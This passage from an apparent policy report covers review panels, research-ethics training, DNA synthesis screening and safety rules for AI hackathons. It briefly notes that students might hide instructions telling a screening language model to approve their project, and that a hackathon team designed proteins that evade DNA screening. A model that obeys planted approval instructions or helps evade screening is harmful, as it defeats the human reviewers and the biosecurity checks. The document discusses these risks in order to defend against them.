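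Panels can also avoid repeating the same argument every year by turning some decisions into general rules. Because most experts wanted better security for the psilocybin project, Greene and colleagues suggest making higher security the default for similar work on psychoactive compounds, perhaps with exceptions for researchers who apply for them. iGEM's White List already does something similar for organisms. After each difficult case, the organiser should consider whether to add a rule, so that the next panel saves time and the next team knows the requirement before it starts.

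Some disagreements will remain, and how a panel combines its members' opinions can matter more than what any one member thinks. Suppose again that a quarter of experts would stop the insect project. About 10% of randomly chosen five-person panels would stop it if that took a majority, compared with 76% if one objection were enough. A majority vote usually overrides a concern that a quarter of experts share, while a veto lets the most anxious reviewer decide nearly everything.

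A better arrangement is to name one person who decides after reading every reviewer's opinion. Greene and colleagues do not propose this, but it follows fairly naturally from their results. Students deserve to know who makes the decision when experts disagree. That person should have no stake in the project, be able to question the team, and write down the decision and the reasons for it. If the project goes ahead although a reviewer wanted to stop it, the note should explain why. Such a note would have been useful to iGEM's committee after its 2015 discussion of gene drives.

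One person can be biased or wrong, so the decider's power should depend on how much a decision burdens the team. Greene and colleagues point out that reviewers have less need to agree about a risk when managing it takes few resources. A decider could therefore grant any reviewer's request for a simple precaution, such as a short training session or a second look at the results before publication, without further debate. Stopping or redesigning a project would require a written case. Most teams would then lose at most an afternoon, and the panel could spend its time on the few decisions that might end a student's project.

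### Using students and language models to sort projects

Even a good panel can consider only a few projects, so somebody has to choose them. Greene and colleagues raise the possibility that people with less experience could do simple sorting, although they think it would be premature to dismiss experts without more research. Their results offer some encouragement, since students rated the projects as riskier than experts did and recommended more precautions (an average of 3.61, against 2.43). Overestimating risk might be a fault in someone who makes the final decision, but it is the safer error in a first reader, because an unnecessary referral takes up half an hour of an expert's time and a missed one may do much more harm. Former participants could do this work, as long as they don't assess their friends' teams.

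Millett and colleagues argue that review by individual experts cannot scale, partly because so few people understand a new technology like gene drives. In 2022 they suggested exploring machine learning or the "wisdom of crowds" (combining many people's separate judgements) to decide which projects need an expert. They hadn't tested the idea and encouraged others to experiment. Language models have improved a lot since then, and an organiser could now have one read every safety form and wiki in a day.

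Such a model would be most useful for tedious comparisons. It could flag an organism that appears on a team's wiki but not on its form, or a part whose risk group doesn't match the one the students gave. It could also draft questions for the team, which would help with the lack of information that Greene's experts complained about. A current model would almost certainly have noticed the Minnesota project, which had "Gene Drives" in its title. The next unexpected project may be harder to notice, because it could involve a technique that became known after the model's training ended. The organiser can reduce that problem by giving the model the committee's latest notes on what to watch for.

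A model might also give steadier ratings than 18 experts, but that would be a poor reason to trust it, because a model that reads all 400 projects may make the same mistake on every one. Asking it five times is not like asking five people, who may make up for one another's blind spots. Students will also use chatbots to fill in their forms, so the model may be reading a fluent account of risks that no student has considered. A few students might even add instructions for the model to approve their project.

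A model should be able to send projects to an expert but not approve them. A person would still look at every form, spending a few minutes on those the model did not flag and much longer on the rest. The organiser should ask the model only whether a project needs attention and why, not for a list of ways to misuse the project. Unpublished forms should go only to a service that keeps them confidential.

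Past cases are too easy a test of the model because it may have been trained on accounts of them. Journals and newspapers, for example, have described the Minnesota gene drive in detail. It is better to run the model on new forms for a season while the reviewers work as usual, without seeing its answers. The decider can then look at the projects that only the model flagged and those that only a person flagged. Experts disagree too much for either list to show with certainty which projects are hazardous, but a serious hazard that the model missed should be easy to recognise once someone has pointed it out.

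A programme with too few reviewers to check every form could have them check a random sample of those the model passed. This protects less than it seems to. If the model passes 300 forms and reviewers check 60 without finding a problem, the other 240 could still plausibly contain a dozen problems.

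## Training students in responsible conduct

Reviewers look at a project a few times at most, so on an ordinary day its safety depends on what the students notice and whom they tell. Organisers usually try to influence this with training. The most closely related large body of evidence comes from courses in responsible conduct of research, which teach students and researchers about topics such as honest data, authorship and the consent of human subjects. These courses rarely deal with dangerous technology, but they also aim to change what people do when nobody is checking.

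### What the courses change

Evaluators often express a course's effect as the difference between average scores with and without the training, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.64, for example, means that the average trained student scores higher than roughly three-quarters of untrained students. A 2009 meta-analysis of 26 ethics programmes for scientists found a modest overall benefit. A larger one in 2017 found an average effect of 0.78 on knowledge but only 0.25 on moral judgement. A more recent meta-analysis of 30 evaluations of research-conduct courses found effects of 0.64 and 0.41, respectively.

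Only five of the 75 results in that last group concerned behaviour, and they came from 121 people. The average effect on behaviour was 0.69, but the category included what people planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it, so a student who said they would report a colleague could count as having changed their behaviour.

*Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications. Of these, 13 claimed that such teaching improves behaviour and 8 claimed that it cannot, and all 21 offered or cited some evidence. Evaluators mostly relied on surveys they had written themselves, and only three publications mentioned observing people as a way to assess a course. Survey answers can be unreliable. In one survey the review cites, 93% of respondents believed they were honest and trustworthy, while 73% admitted to having recently lied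 or cheated.

Little has improved since then. Van Loon, Crean and colleagues searched 162 articles for *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (2026) and found 15 questionnaires about research conduct with any published evidence of reliability or validity. Two of them cover behaviour.

The few studies that observed behaviour directly are discouraging. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found two such studies on honesty in laboratory settings and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, though Schwitzgebel considered the research too limited for a firm conclusion. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey at an Ethiopian university, found no significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct, but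 this is weak evidence because the survey relied on self-reports and did not assign anyone to training.

Training may do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that the intervention did not work as hoped and seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise what they did. It also cites earlier evidence that some courses leave trainees overconfident about handling ethical problems. Such overconfidence is a particular worry for a safety programme that relies on people asking for help.

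Plagiarism is a partial exception. In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two researchers who had reviewed such interventions said that plagiarism training seemed more effective than general training in research integrity. This is probably because plagiarism is a narrow problem with a correct procedure that students can practise. A specific instruction such as "tell this person the same day if the model does something outside its test environment" gives students much more to practise than "act responsibly" does.

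### Practising a decision and debating one

The pooled results suggest that the benefit of case discussion, which many ethics teachers regard as the best format, depends on how students discuss the case. In some courses, students debated cases in a detached way, as problems about what is right. In others, they had to imagine handling the problem themselves, with the emotions and social pressure that come with it. The average effect on judgement was 0.13 in the detached courses and 0.63 in the more personal ones. For knowledge, the effects were 0.48 and 1.01.

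These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Nobody randomly assigned students to either kind of course, and each average rests on about a dozen results or fewer. The analysts also tried hundreds of statistical models before choosing the ones that fitted best, which makes it easier to find chance patterns. But a trainer loses nothing by acting on the finding. The trainer can ask students what they would say to a teammate who wanted them to keep quiet, instead of asking whether a character was right to keep quiet.

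Teaching students the rules improved their knowledge of the rules but not their judgement, perhaps because students think less about a problem when they already have the official answer. A trainer can avoid this by presenting the case before the rule.

Short courses are harder to assess. Those under five hours did worse overall, although a few had large effects on narrow tests. An hour is probably enough to teach one procedure, but it is unlikely to change someone's character.

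Students may also learn from one another. *A narrative review of undergraduate peer-based healthcare ethics teaching* describes a study of 171 dietetics students in three clinical programmes. Scores on a test of moral reasoning rose more in programmes that encouraged students to discuss dilemmas with their peers, and programme length made no difference. In a study of 52 nursing students, those who talked about ethical problems outside class were more likely to improve. Students who like such conversations may have improved anyway, and the test measures general moral reasoning rather than conduct in a laboratory.

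### The supervisor's part in chemistry accidents

Training alone is not enough to prevent laboratory accidents. At Texas Tech University in 2010, a graduate student lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated. The research group limited such compounds to 100 milligrams, but the student and a colleague had made about 10 grams, 100 times the limit. Supervisors had communicated the limit mainly by word of mouth. Federal investigators also found that the laboratory had had earlier incidents and that the university had no good system for learning from them.

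In 2016, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii lost an arm when a tank of gas for feeding bacteria exploded. The laboratory had passed a safety inspection two months earlier. The day before the accident, a small explosion occurred inside a similar tank, but work continued despite this near miss. A general safety course might have covered flammable gases, but the researcher needed a group that would stop an experiment when a tank made a strange noise.

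In a 2014 report on academic chemistry, the US National Research Council gave the principal investigator a central role in safety culture. This fits how students learn, since they spend an hour in a safety course and then several years watching what their professor does when an experiment is late. The council also recommended that researchers analyse hazards as part of planning each experiment, so that safety does not depend on what they remember from a general course.

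Olsen and Lee (2025) make a similar complaint about biology in *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). They write that American laboratories always require biosafety training but that some trainees do only the minimum needed for compliance.

The chemistry accidents are a reason for student programmes to train supervisors before students. Supervisors are fewer and usually stay longer. They mainly need to practise responding well to bad news, because a student whose first report of a mistake gets an irritated reply may not report another.

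### iGEM's workshops and the students who taught other teams

Biology students can finish a degree without learning about deliberate misuse. Olsen and Lee know of no required biosecurity course for general life science students, undergraduate or graduate, and say that courses on responsible research often leave the subject out. iGEM has tried to fill this gap, starting with its first Values and Risks workshops in 2020. In 2021 it added a workshop on dual use, a Responsibility Fellows scheme and a safety and security grant. By 2022, it was also running workshops on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and on using engineered organisms outside containment.

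iGEM did a lot in those three years, but its history of its safety work does not evaluate any of it. The history lists the workshops as achievements, without attendance figures or any test of what people learned. An evaluation would have been difficult. Olsen and Lee note that students mostly choose whether to take part in biosecurity programmes like iGEM's, so those who attend probably cared more about the subject to begin with. iGEM also could not have used an existing questionnaire, because none of the 15 that van Loon and colleagues analysed covers ethical concerns about new biotechnology or other new technology.

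Some of the most promising material came from students. In 2015 a team from Bielefeld University in Germany wrote a report on dual use that iGEM still recommended to other teams eight years later. In 2018 another Bielefeld team found a dual-use concern in its project, even though the project involved no pathogens. It asked the community for its views, made materials to help other teams think about the issue, and gave teams that used them a button to display on their wikis. The same year, a team from Singapore wrote a guide to getting iGEM's permission to take biomanufactured products out of the laboratory safely.

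The button and the Singapore guide both outlast the team that made them. The button is clever because it costs almost nothing and lets the next team see that others took the subject seriously, but it does not show that anybody changed an experiment. The Singapore guide might be more useful for changing experiments, because it helps students complete a specific task they would otherwise be tempted to skip.

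### Choosing a format

The table compares four formats for a programme with 20 students in five teams and gives rough estimates of the time each format would take the organiser and mentors.

| Format | Cost | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Online module | A day or two to write, then very little | Teaches facts about as well as a classroom does; no good evidence on conduct |
| Case discussion | About 3 hours, including preparation | Better for judgement if students practise a response; weak if they only debate |
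| Work on the team's own project | About 30 minutes of expert time per team | Fits the advice from chemistry; little direct testing |
| Mentoring | 30 minutes per team every two weeks, or 15 hours over three months | Accidents suggest that supervisors matter a great deal; few trials of coaching |

Cheap training formats have been studied the most because they are easy to evaluate. A questionnaire can show within an hour whether students remember a rule, but a good mentor might prevent an accident months later, which is harder to measure. Choosing formats only by the strength of the published evidence would therefore favour online modules, which is how many universities ended up with training that students click through.

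An organiser with little money could put the rules in a ten-minute module and use the one meeting everyone attends to practise a case. The rest of the budget should go to mentors. The safety form can include work on the team's own project, but a list of questions may not be enough. iGEM students' average risk ratings hardly changed after they answered questions about possible harms, so students probably need someone to question their answers.

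### A 60-minute session for a student AI group

Olsen and Lee provide six fictional cases, two of them about AI tools, with discussion questions and timed lesson plans. In one plan, students spend 10 minutes reading a case, 30 to 35 minutes on the questions, and 5 to 10 minutes on how researchers could adopt a security mindset. Their plan for a journal club ends with the participants' own projects. The session below, which nobody has tested, combines these two plans and adds role play because the more personal courses did much better.

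In this case, a fictional student society is building an AI agent to answer email and book rooms for campus clubs. On Tuesday night, Ana is testing it with made-up accounts in what the team believes is a closed environment when a real student writes back to thank her for a booking. The message did no harm, the demonstration is on Thursday, and the team's supervisor is travelling. Ben, who set up the test environment, says it was one wrong address and he has already fixed it.

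| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The facilitator explains that the case is fictional and that nobody has to talk about their own mistakes |
| 5–12 | Students read the case alone and write down what Ana should do in the next ten minutes |
| 12–30 | In pairs, they act out the conversation between Ana and Ben, then swap roles |
| 30–42 | The facilitator reveals that the agent sent 11 messages to real people over two weeks, one of which included a club member's phone number; groups of four decide what to do and write a three-sentence report |
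| 42–55 | Each team writes down one thing that could go wrong in its own project, how it would notice, and whom it would tell |
| 55–60 | The facilitator explains the group's reporting rule and collects the answers |

In the role play, Ben has a reasonable argument. He has fixed the fault, and the team could lose its demonstration if the fault is reported. Most students will say on paper that Ana should report the fault, but many will find it harder to say so to a friend who is tired and a little defensive. If a pair agrees too quickly, the facilitator can ask how Ben knows there was only one wrong address. He doesn't, and neither he nor Ana has looked at the log.

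The second part makes staying silent more awkward, because a student who decided to say nothing on Tuesday now has to report the messages and explain the delay. Olsen and Lee use a similar pressure in one of their longer cases, where a scientist on probation pricks himself with a contaminated needle and tells nobody because he fears losing his job. Some groups will want to cancel the demonstration. The facilitator can ask whether a recording would do, since people are more willing to report a problem if they can still save some of their work.

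The rule comes last and should fit in two sentences, for example: "If a system acts outside its test environment, stop it and tell the safety contact the same day. You will not lose your place for reporting it." The organiser has to be able to keep that promise. Someone should also reply to each team's answers within a week, because students who get no reply will reasonably conclude that the exercise was for show.

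Olsen and Lee advise against cutting off a good conversation to get through all the questions, so the facilitator should let it continue and drop something else. The last 18 minutes of this session should stay, though, because they connect the story to the students' own work.

### Teaching about misuse without spreading it

Ana's case is about an accident, so it contains little that anyone could misuse. Training about deliberate harm is harder, because a vivid example may be an information hazard. The EBRC's Malice Analysis workshop has to deal with this problem. After an introduction and a case study, researchers discuss in groups how someone could misuse their work. They use a framework from the US National Academies that covers how usable the technology is, how well it would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what could reduce the harm. These questions are sensible, but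 answering them can also lead skilled people to invent attacks.

Olsen and Lee reduce the risk in their written cases by inventing the people, places and pathogens, and they say the cases are not meant to create experts. In one case, a professor's protein design tool has raised an alarm about a user abroad. Students have to decide whether to answer the user's email, whom to contact and whether to restrict the tool. None of these decisions requires knowing how to make a toxin.

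The same approach works for AI. A trainer can describe what a model did after its safeguard failed and how long it took anyone to notice, without showing the prompt that bypassed the safeguard. When students discuss their own projects, the facilitator should ask who could get hurt and how the team would find out. A student who thinks of a specific method of attack should take it to the safety contact privately, and no one should write it on the whiteboard or in the shared notes.

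The user in the protein design case works in a fictional country with a rumoured weapons programme, which could lead students to think that misuse is something foreigners do. Olsen and Lee ask whether a researcher's country of origin should bring extra scrutiny. Facilitators should leave time for that question, especially when the students come from many countries.

Trainers can also be too cautious about describing hazards. Students who hear only that "some techniques are dangerous" will not recognise a dangerous one. In 2016, even a qualified biosafety professional read about a gene drive without seeing a reason for concern. Telling that reviewer that a gene drive can spread an altered gene through a wild population would have been enough. Students can learn from that description what to look for and why it matters, and it does not help anyone build a gene drive.

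## Screening DNA orders at the supplier

Forms, reviews and training work better when students are open about their plans. A company that makes DNA depends less on that openness, because it can read the sequence a student orders before making it. *Synthesis screening* means checking both the sequence and the customer. A handful of companies began screening voluntarily, and governments have only recently moved to require it.

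### What a supplier checks

The supplier's software compares each order with databases of pathogen and toxin genes, mostly from pathogens and toxins that governments control. If it finds a close match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, look further into the customer, or refuse. This decision is hard to automate because a harmless bacterium's gene can look like one from a dangerous relative.

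The checks on customers depend on what they order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the main industry protocol. For an ordinary order, the company takes contact details and checks the name against national databases. For a sequence from a controlled pathogen, it also verifies the customer independently and asks what the DNA is for. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advises suppliers to check the institution too, including whether it legally exists and has a reason to use synthetic DNA. Do-it-yourself biologists often have no institution to check. The American government's 2010 guidance suggests asking such customers for references.

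iGEM adds a check of its own. A commercial partner runs industry-standard software over all the genetic parts that teams use, so it may catch a part whose risks the students overlooked on their safety form. But the software can only recognise dangerous sequences, so it would probably have passed the Minnesota team's gene drive. Student teams have also tested suppliers' screening and reported gaps to the industry, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*.

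### The "standards war" of 2009

Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first companies to screen its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of the most strictly controlled pathogens. The software did not send sequences to an outside database, which mattered to customers who wanted to keep their designs secret.

Other companies had less reason to screen orders until June 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of the smallpox virus's genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The reporter had asked scientists how to make the fragment as safe as possible, but the story still embarrassed the industry. That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium. It worked with the FBI to develop a way to report suspicious orders, which was ready in October 2007, according to *Double-Edged DNA*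 in *Issues in Science and Technology*. But the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually stopped functioning.

Five German companies had meanwhile formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which spent more than a year drafting a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare every order with GenBank, a public database of known DNA sequences, and a human expert would judge the closest match. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* adds that if the expert confirmed a risk, the company would have to refuse the order unless the customer was legitimate and could show a benevolent purpose.

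In the summer of 2009, two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in the United States, proposed a cheaper and faster but less thorough way to screen orders. Their software would check orders against a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating, and no human would review the results. Critics objected that this was less effective than what many companies already did, and *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". By September, GeneArt and DNA2.0 had withdrawn the proposal.

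The stricter code probably won because it required little change from most companies. Scientific American reported that most already had people investigate matches. A company that was paying for experts had nothing to gain from a standard that let its rivals skip them. The government was also preparing its own guidance, and an industry that had just lowered its standards would have risked regulation.

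The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. About two weeks later, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The IGSC, rather than the IASB, became the main industry body, but its protocol also required an expert to review possible matches, as the IASB had advocated.

European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) reported that the five founders said they had 80% of the market. About a decade later, *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* gave the same figure for the IGSC's share of the synthetic DNA used in research. It would be a coincidence if the share had stayed the same while the market and membership changed, so people may have kept repeating the first estimate.

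The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its final guidance for DNA suppliers in October 2010. It recommended that they check sequences and customers, watch for signs of an improper buyer, and contact the FBI about concerns they could not resolve. Commenters had asked the government for a database of dangerous sequences, but HHS replied that nobody yet had objective criteria for choosing which genes to include from organisms that were not already regulated. The guidance was voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than they already followed.

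### Why screening lasted without a law

A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that most companies were following the guidance. It helped that there were so few large suppliers. Five companies can agree on a protocol in one meeting, and none of them has to worry much about losing business if its main competitors have also signed. Under an IGSC arrangement, a company that receives a seriously worrying order also alerts the other members, which makes it harder for a customer refused by one to buy from another.

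Reputation mattered too. When the IGSC launched, GeneArt's chief executive, Ralf Wagner, said that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record" (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). His statement is believable, even in a press release, because it admits a commercial interest. If someone misused DNA from one company, customers and regulators would probably blame the others as well.

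Companies also faced legal risk, although no law required them to screen. A 2004 American law made producing smallpox virus without permission punishable by 25 years to life in prison. It defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that they could help commit a serious crime just by filling an order. Epstein and colleagues write that the first consortium wanted to lobby for clearer rules as well as to prevent misuse.

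Large customers can insist on screening, but the clearest example dates only from 2022, when California required its State University system, and asked the University of California, to write guidance on buying synthetic genes only from suppliers with safeguards. The federal government had even more buying power through its research grants, as the 2015 report pointed out, but did not use it until 2024.

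### Rising costs and suppliers outside the consortium

DNA has become much cheaper to make, but the cost of screening orders has not fallen as much. If checking an order cost $10, it would add 2% to the price of a $500 gene and 20% to the price of a $50 one. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, by two people at the supplier Twist Bioscience, attributes much of the expense to false alarms, because interpreting the results generally takes someone with a PhD in bioinformatics. The smallest companies have the least reason to pay for that expertise.

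Free software can help suppliers screen orders. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, compares orders with a database of hazards while both are encrypted, so the supplier doesn't have to reveal its customers' designs and nobody can read the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers another free tool. Suppliers that use either tool still need someone to look into suspicious customers.

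Most suppliers are outside the consortium. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that there are more than 700 known providers worldwide and that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. This is compatible with the 80% figure, because a few large companies can make most of the DNA, and some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues say that suppliers in many poorer countries don't screen because governments have not considered the issue, rather than because anyone opposes it.

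The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of *companies* to check both orders and customers by 2030, which is much harder than covering 80% of supply. Because a company can screen orders and still do it badly, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add a second target, for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

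Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so there is no parcel for a supplier to hold back. AI design tools also weaken screening that relies on lists, because a newly designed protein may not closely resemble anything on them. Google DeepMind has developed a prototype called SynthID Bio that marks AI-designed proteins so that suppliers could recognise them. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes it as a proof of concept. SynthID Bio could help only with designs from tools that add the mark.

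### From guidance to requirements

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), made the earlier advice a condition of federal research funding. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. President Trump cancelled the Biden order behind it before that date, and on 5 May he signed an order giving OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

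The replacement took 18 months. The White House published it on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main changes. Suppliers, who could previously vouch for themselves, will need certification. They must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of hazardous sequences and test whether suppliers catch them. New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

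Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against the whole institution, much as it can under the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, which should lead universities to take the rules seriously. An iGEM team that buys DNA through an American university will probably have to follow the same rules.

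The policy doesn't cover people who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts their share of American research on human pathogens at an estimated 25%. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises further reactions reported in *Science*. Drew Endy considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the policy but expected it to burden universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use.

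Congress could extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so (S. 3741) in January 2026, and the House has its own bipartisan bill (H.R. 10197). NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term. In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

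Companies rarely ask for regulation, but DNA suppliers that already screen orders would benefit from a screening requirement because their cheaper rivals would have to pay for screening too. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) support a requirement but warn that it could favour large companies, which can absorb the cost more easily.

Mehta and Hopkins also compare efforts abroad. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act, which Mehta and Hopkins expect to be adopted in 2027, would legally require screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. New Zealand's bill would also require screening, but it has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms. American rules may have more effect abroad than any of these, since the United States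 buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers want those customers. Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

### Could AI companies do the same?

DNA screening works as well as it does because a few suppliers fill most orders, they sell a physical product they can withhold, they know who is buying, and they have at least the beginnings of a shared list of hazards. The table compares these suppliers with three kinds of AI company: those that run models on their own servers, those that rent out computing power, and those that host developers' models for download.

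| Condition | DNA suppliers | Hosted AI models | Cloud computing | Model-sharing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes, by volume | Yes, for the most capable models | For large training runs, but not for small jobs | Mostly, though a developer can upload elsewhere |
| Physical product | Yes, except with benchtop machines | No, but the company keeps control of the model | Yes, the hardware stays with the company | No |
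| Identifiable buyer | Yes | Partly | Usually | Rarely, for downloads |
| Shared list of hazards | Partly | No general list | No | No general list |

Companies that host AI models are the closest equivalent to DNA suppliers. They can refuse a request or close an account, and they can keep checking how a customer uses the model, whereas a DNA supplier loses control once it ships the order. But they often know little about their customers, since a payment card doesn't show whether someone asking about viruses works in a laboratory. Customers they refuse may also be able to run an open-weight model themselves.

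Cloud companies know who is paying and can switch off the machines, but they usually can't see what the work is for, because customers expect privacy. They can measure how much computing a job uses, but that reveals little about how dangerous it is. SecureDNA's encrypted comparison shows that a supplier can sometimes check an order without reading it. To copy that method, a cloud company would need a definition of a dangerous training run that software could apply.

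*Model-sharing sites* have the least control, since their main chance to check a model is before they publish it. The developer may be able to limit downloads to approved users, but any of them could pass the file on. Like a benchtop synthesiser, an open-weight model lets people work where the supplier cannot see them. The new American policy tries to keep a check inside the synthesiser, which is harder to do with a model that its user can retrain.

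The missing list may be the hardest of these problems to fix. DNA companies could start screening early because governments had already listed dangerous pathogens for other reasons, such as export control. AI companies have no such list. Even in biology, agreement has been slow. The IGSC's members share a database, but *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned in 2024 that companies were still developing their lists independently, so one might accept an order that another would flag.

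DNA suppliers are still a useful second check on AI projects in biology. A student who designs a protein with an AI tool usually has to order the DNA for it, and Mehta and Hopkins regard this step from digital sequence to physical material as the key point for stopping misuse. Many other AI projects have no comparable step; an AI agent can break into a website and do damage without anyone making or shipping a physical product.

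A student programme can recreate some of these conditions on a small scale. An organiser who gives out accounts for a hosted model is the only supplier of those accounts, knows every participant's name, and can use the three-tier project list as the list of hazards. The organiser can also withhold an account until someone has read the team's plan. This gives students who need the account a reason to submit a plan, but not those who already pay for their own.

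## Running a safety review at an AI hackathon

When projects last all summer, an organiser can spend a week reading every plan before handing out accounts. At a weekend hackathon, a team that waits until Saturday evening for an answer has lost half its time. iGEM's two rounds of forms and its Check-Ins, which can take days, are too slow for such an event. The organiser can still set conditions at registration, bar a short list of work, check each idea quickly before the team builds it, and look again before anything goes online. The event also needs an adviser whom teams can reach at odd hours and someone who remains responsible after the weekend.

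iGEM's own weekend event offers little to copy. Skenderovic describes workshops on markets and pitching at its startup hackathon in March 2026 but mentions no safety review, though the teams were there to pitch ideas rather than build them.

### What three contests put in writing

The AIxBio Hackathon ran from 24 to 26 April 2026, online and in London, Berlin and San Francisco. Its organisers were Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons; BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety; and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Teams built defences such as software for screening DNA orders, and participants needed no biosecurity experience. More than 550 people signed up and teams submitted more than 85 projects, according to the *Program* (2026) of CyberBio26, a workshop on the security of biological systems.

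Bits to Binders was a protein design contest that doctoral students at the University of Texas at Austin ran in 2024. Kosonocky (2026) recalls in *The origin story of the BioML Society* that 28 teams used AI tools to design proteins that help immune cells recognise a cancer, and that a company tested 12,000 of the designs.

EBRC's *Obfuscating Biological Sequences to Ethically Reveal Vulnerabilities* (OBSERV, 2021) contains the most complete rules. They are for a pilot that two graduate students planned for May 2021, in which up to 20 teams would look for weaknesses in DNA suppliers' screening.

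| | AIxBio | Bits to Binders | OBSERV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned work | Organisers rejected tracks that would directly stress-test biosafety measures | None mentioned, but organisers set the only task | Ordering any of the contest's sequences from a company |
| Sensitive findings | A session on responsible disclosure | None mentioned | Confidential; urgent ones go to the organisers at once |
| Publication | After a hazard review, with risky code and data held back | Designs and results posted openly | A summary, possibly without details |
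| Who decides | Not named | Not named | The organisers, with outside advice |

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) set out the AIxBio safeguards in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* before the event, so they describe a plan. Someone signing up could easily have missed it. The London sign-up page, BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon* (2026), mentions neither barred work nor dangerous findings. Nor does the San Francisco page, Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026), or Kamil's call for entries, *AIxBio Hackathon*. Participants may have got the rules elsewhere, perhaps at the opening briefing, but by then they had already chosen to come.

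Rejecting a track also doesn't stop a team from choosing a similar project. One of the three overall winners at AIxBio presented AI-designed proteins that bypass screening and a defence against them. The team may have been careful, and the organisers may have reviewed its work closely. Still, banning certain tracks doesn't make clear whether a project like this one is allowed, so a list of barred work should apply to individual projects.

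Bits to Binders avoided most of this by having every team design proteins to attach to the same molecule on cancer cells. The organisers ordered the DNA themselves. Neither Kosonocky's account nor UT Austin's *BioML Challenge 2024 Kick-Off* (2024) mentions a safety rule. The submitted sequences and test results are public in the code repository *bits-to-binders* (Kosonocky, 2026). Publishing them was probably fine with this target, but it would be a poor policy for a contest in which teams chose their own targets.

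OBSERV had the riskiest subject and the strictest conditions. Only students and postdocs at American institutions with a link to EBRC could enter, and they first had to attend a three-and-a-half-hour workshop on misuse. The organisers would pass sequences to the companies without telling either side who the other was. A deliberate leak would disqualify the whole team. A participant who felt uncomfortable reporting an urgent finding to the organisers could go to a named member of EBRC's staff instead. Most hackathons don't need all these measures, but the alternative contact is worth copying anywhere.

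### A timetable for the weekend

The timetable below is a suggestion for an event that opens on a Friday evening.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Registration | Applicants read the list of barred work and accept the conditions |
| Friday, 18:00–21:00 | Safety briefing; teams form and send in their ideas |
| Saturday, from 08:00 | Reviewers check the ideas, and each team starts building once it is cleared |
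| Saturday and Sunday | An adviser is on call |
| Sunday, 12:00 | Teams describe what they want to demonstrate |
| Sunday, 15:00 | Private submission, then demonstrations |
| Next two weeks | Reviewers clear entries for publication |
| Next six months | A named owner handles whatever comes up |

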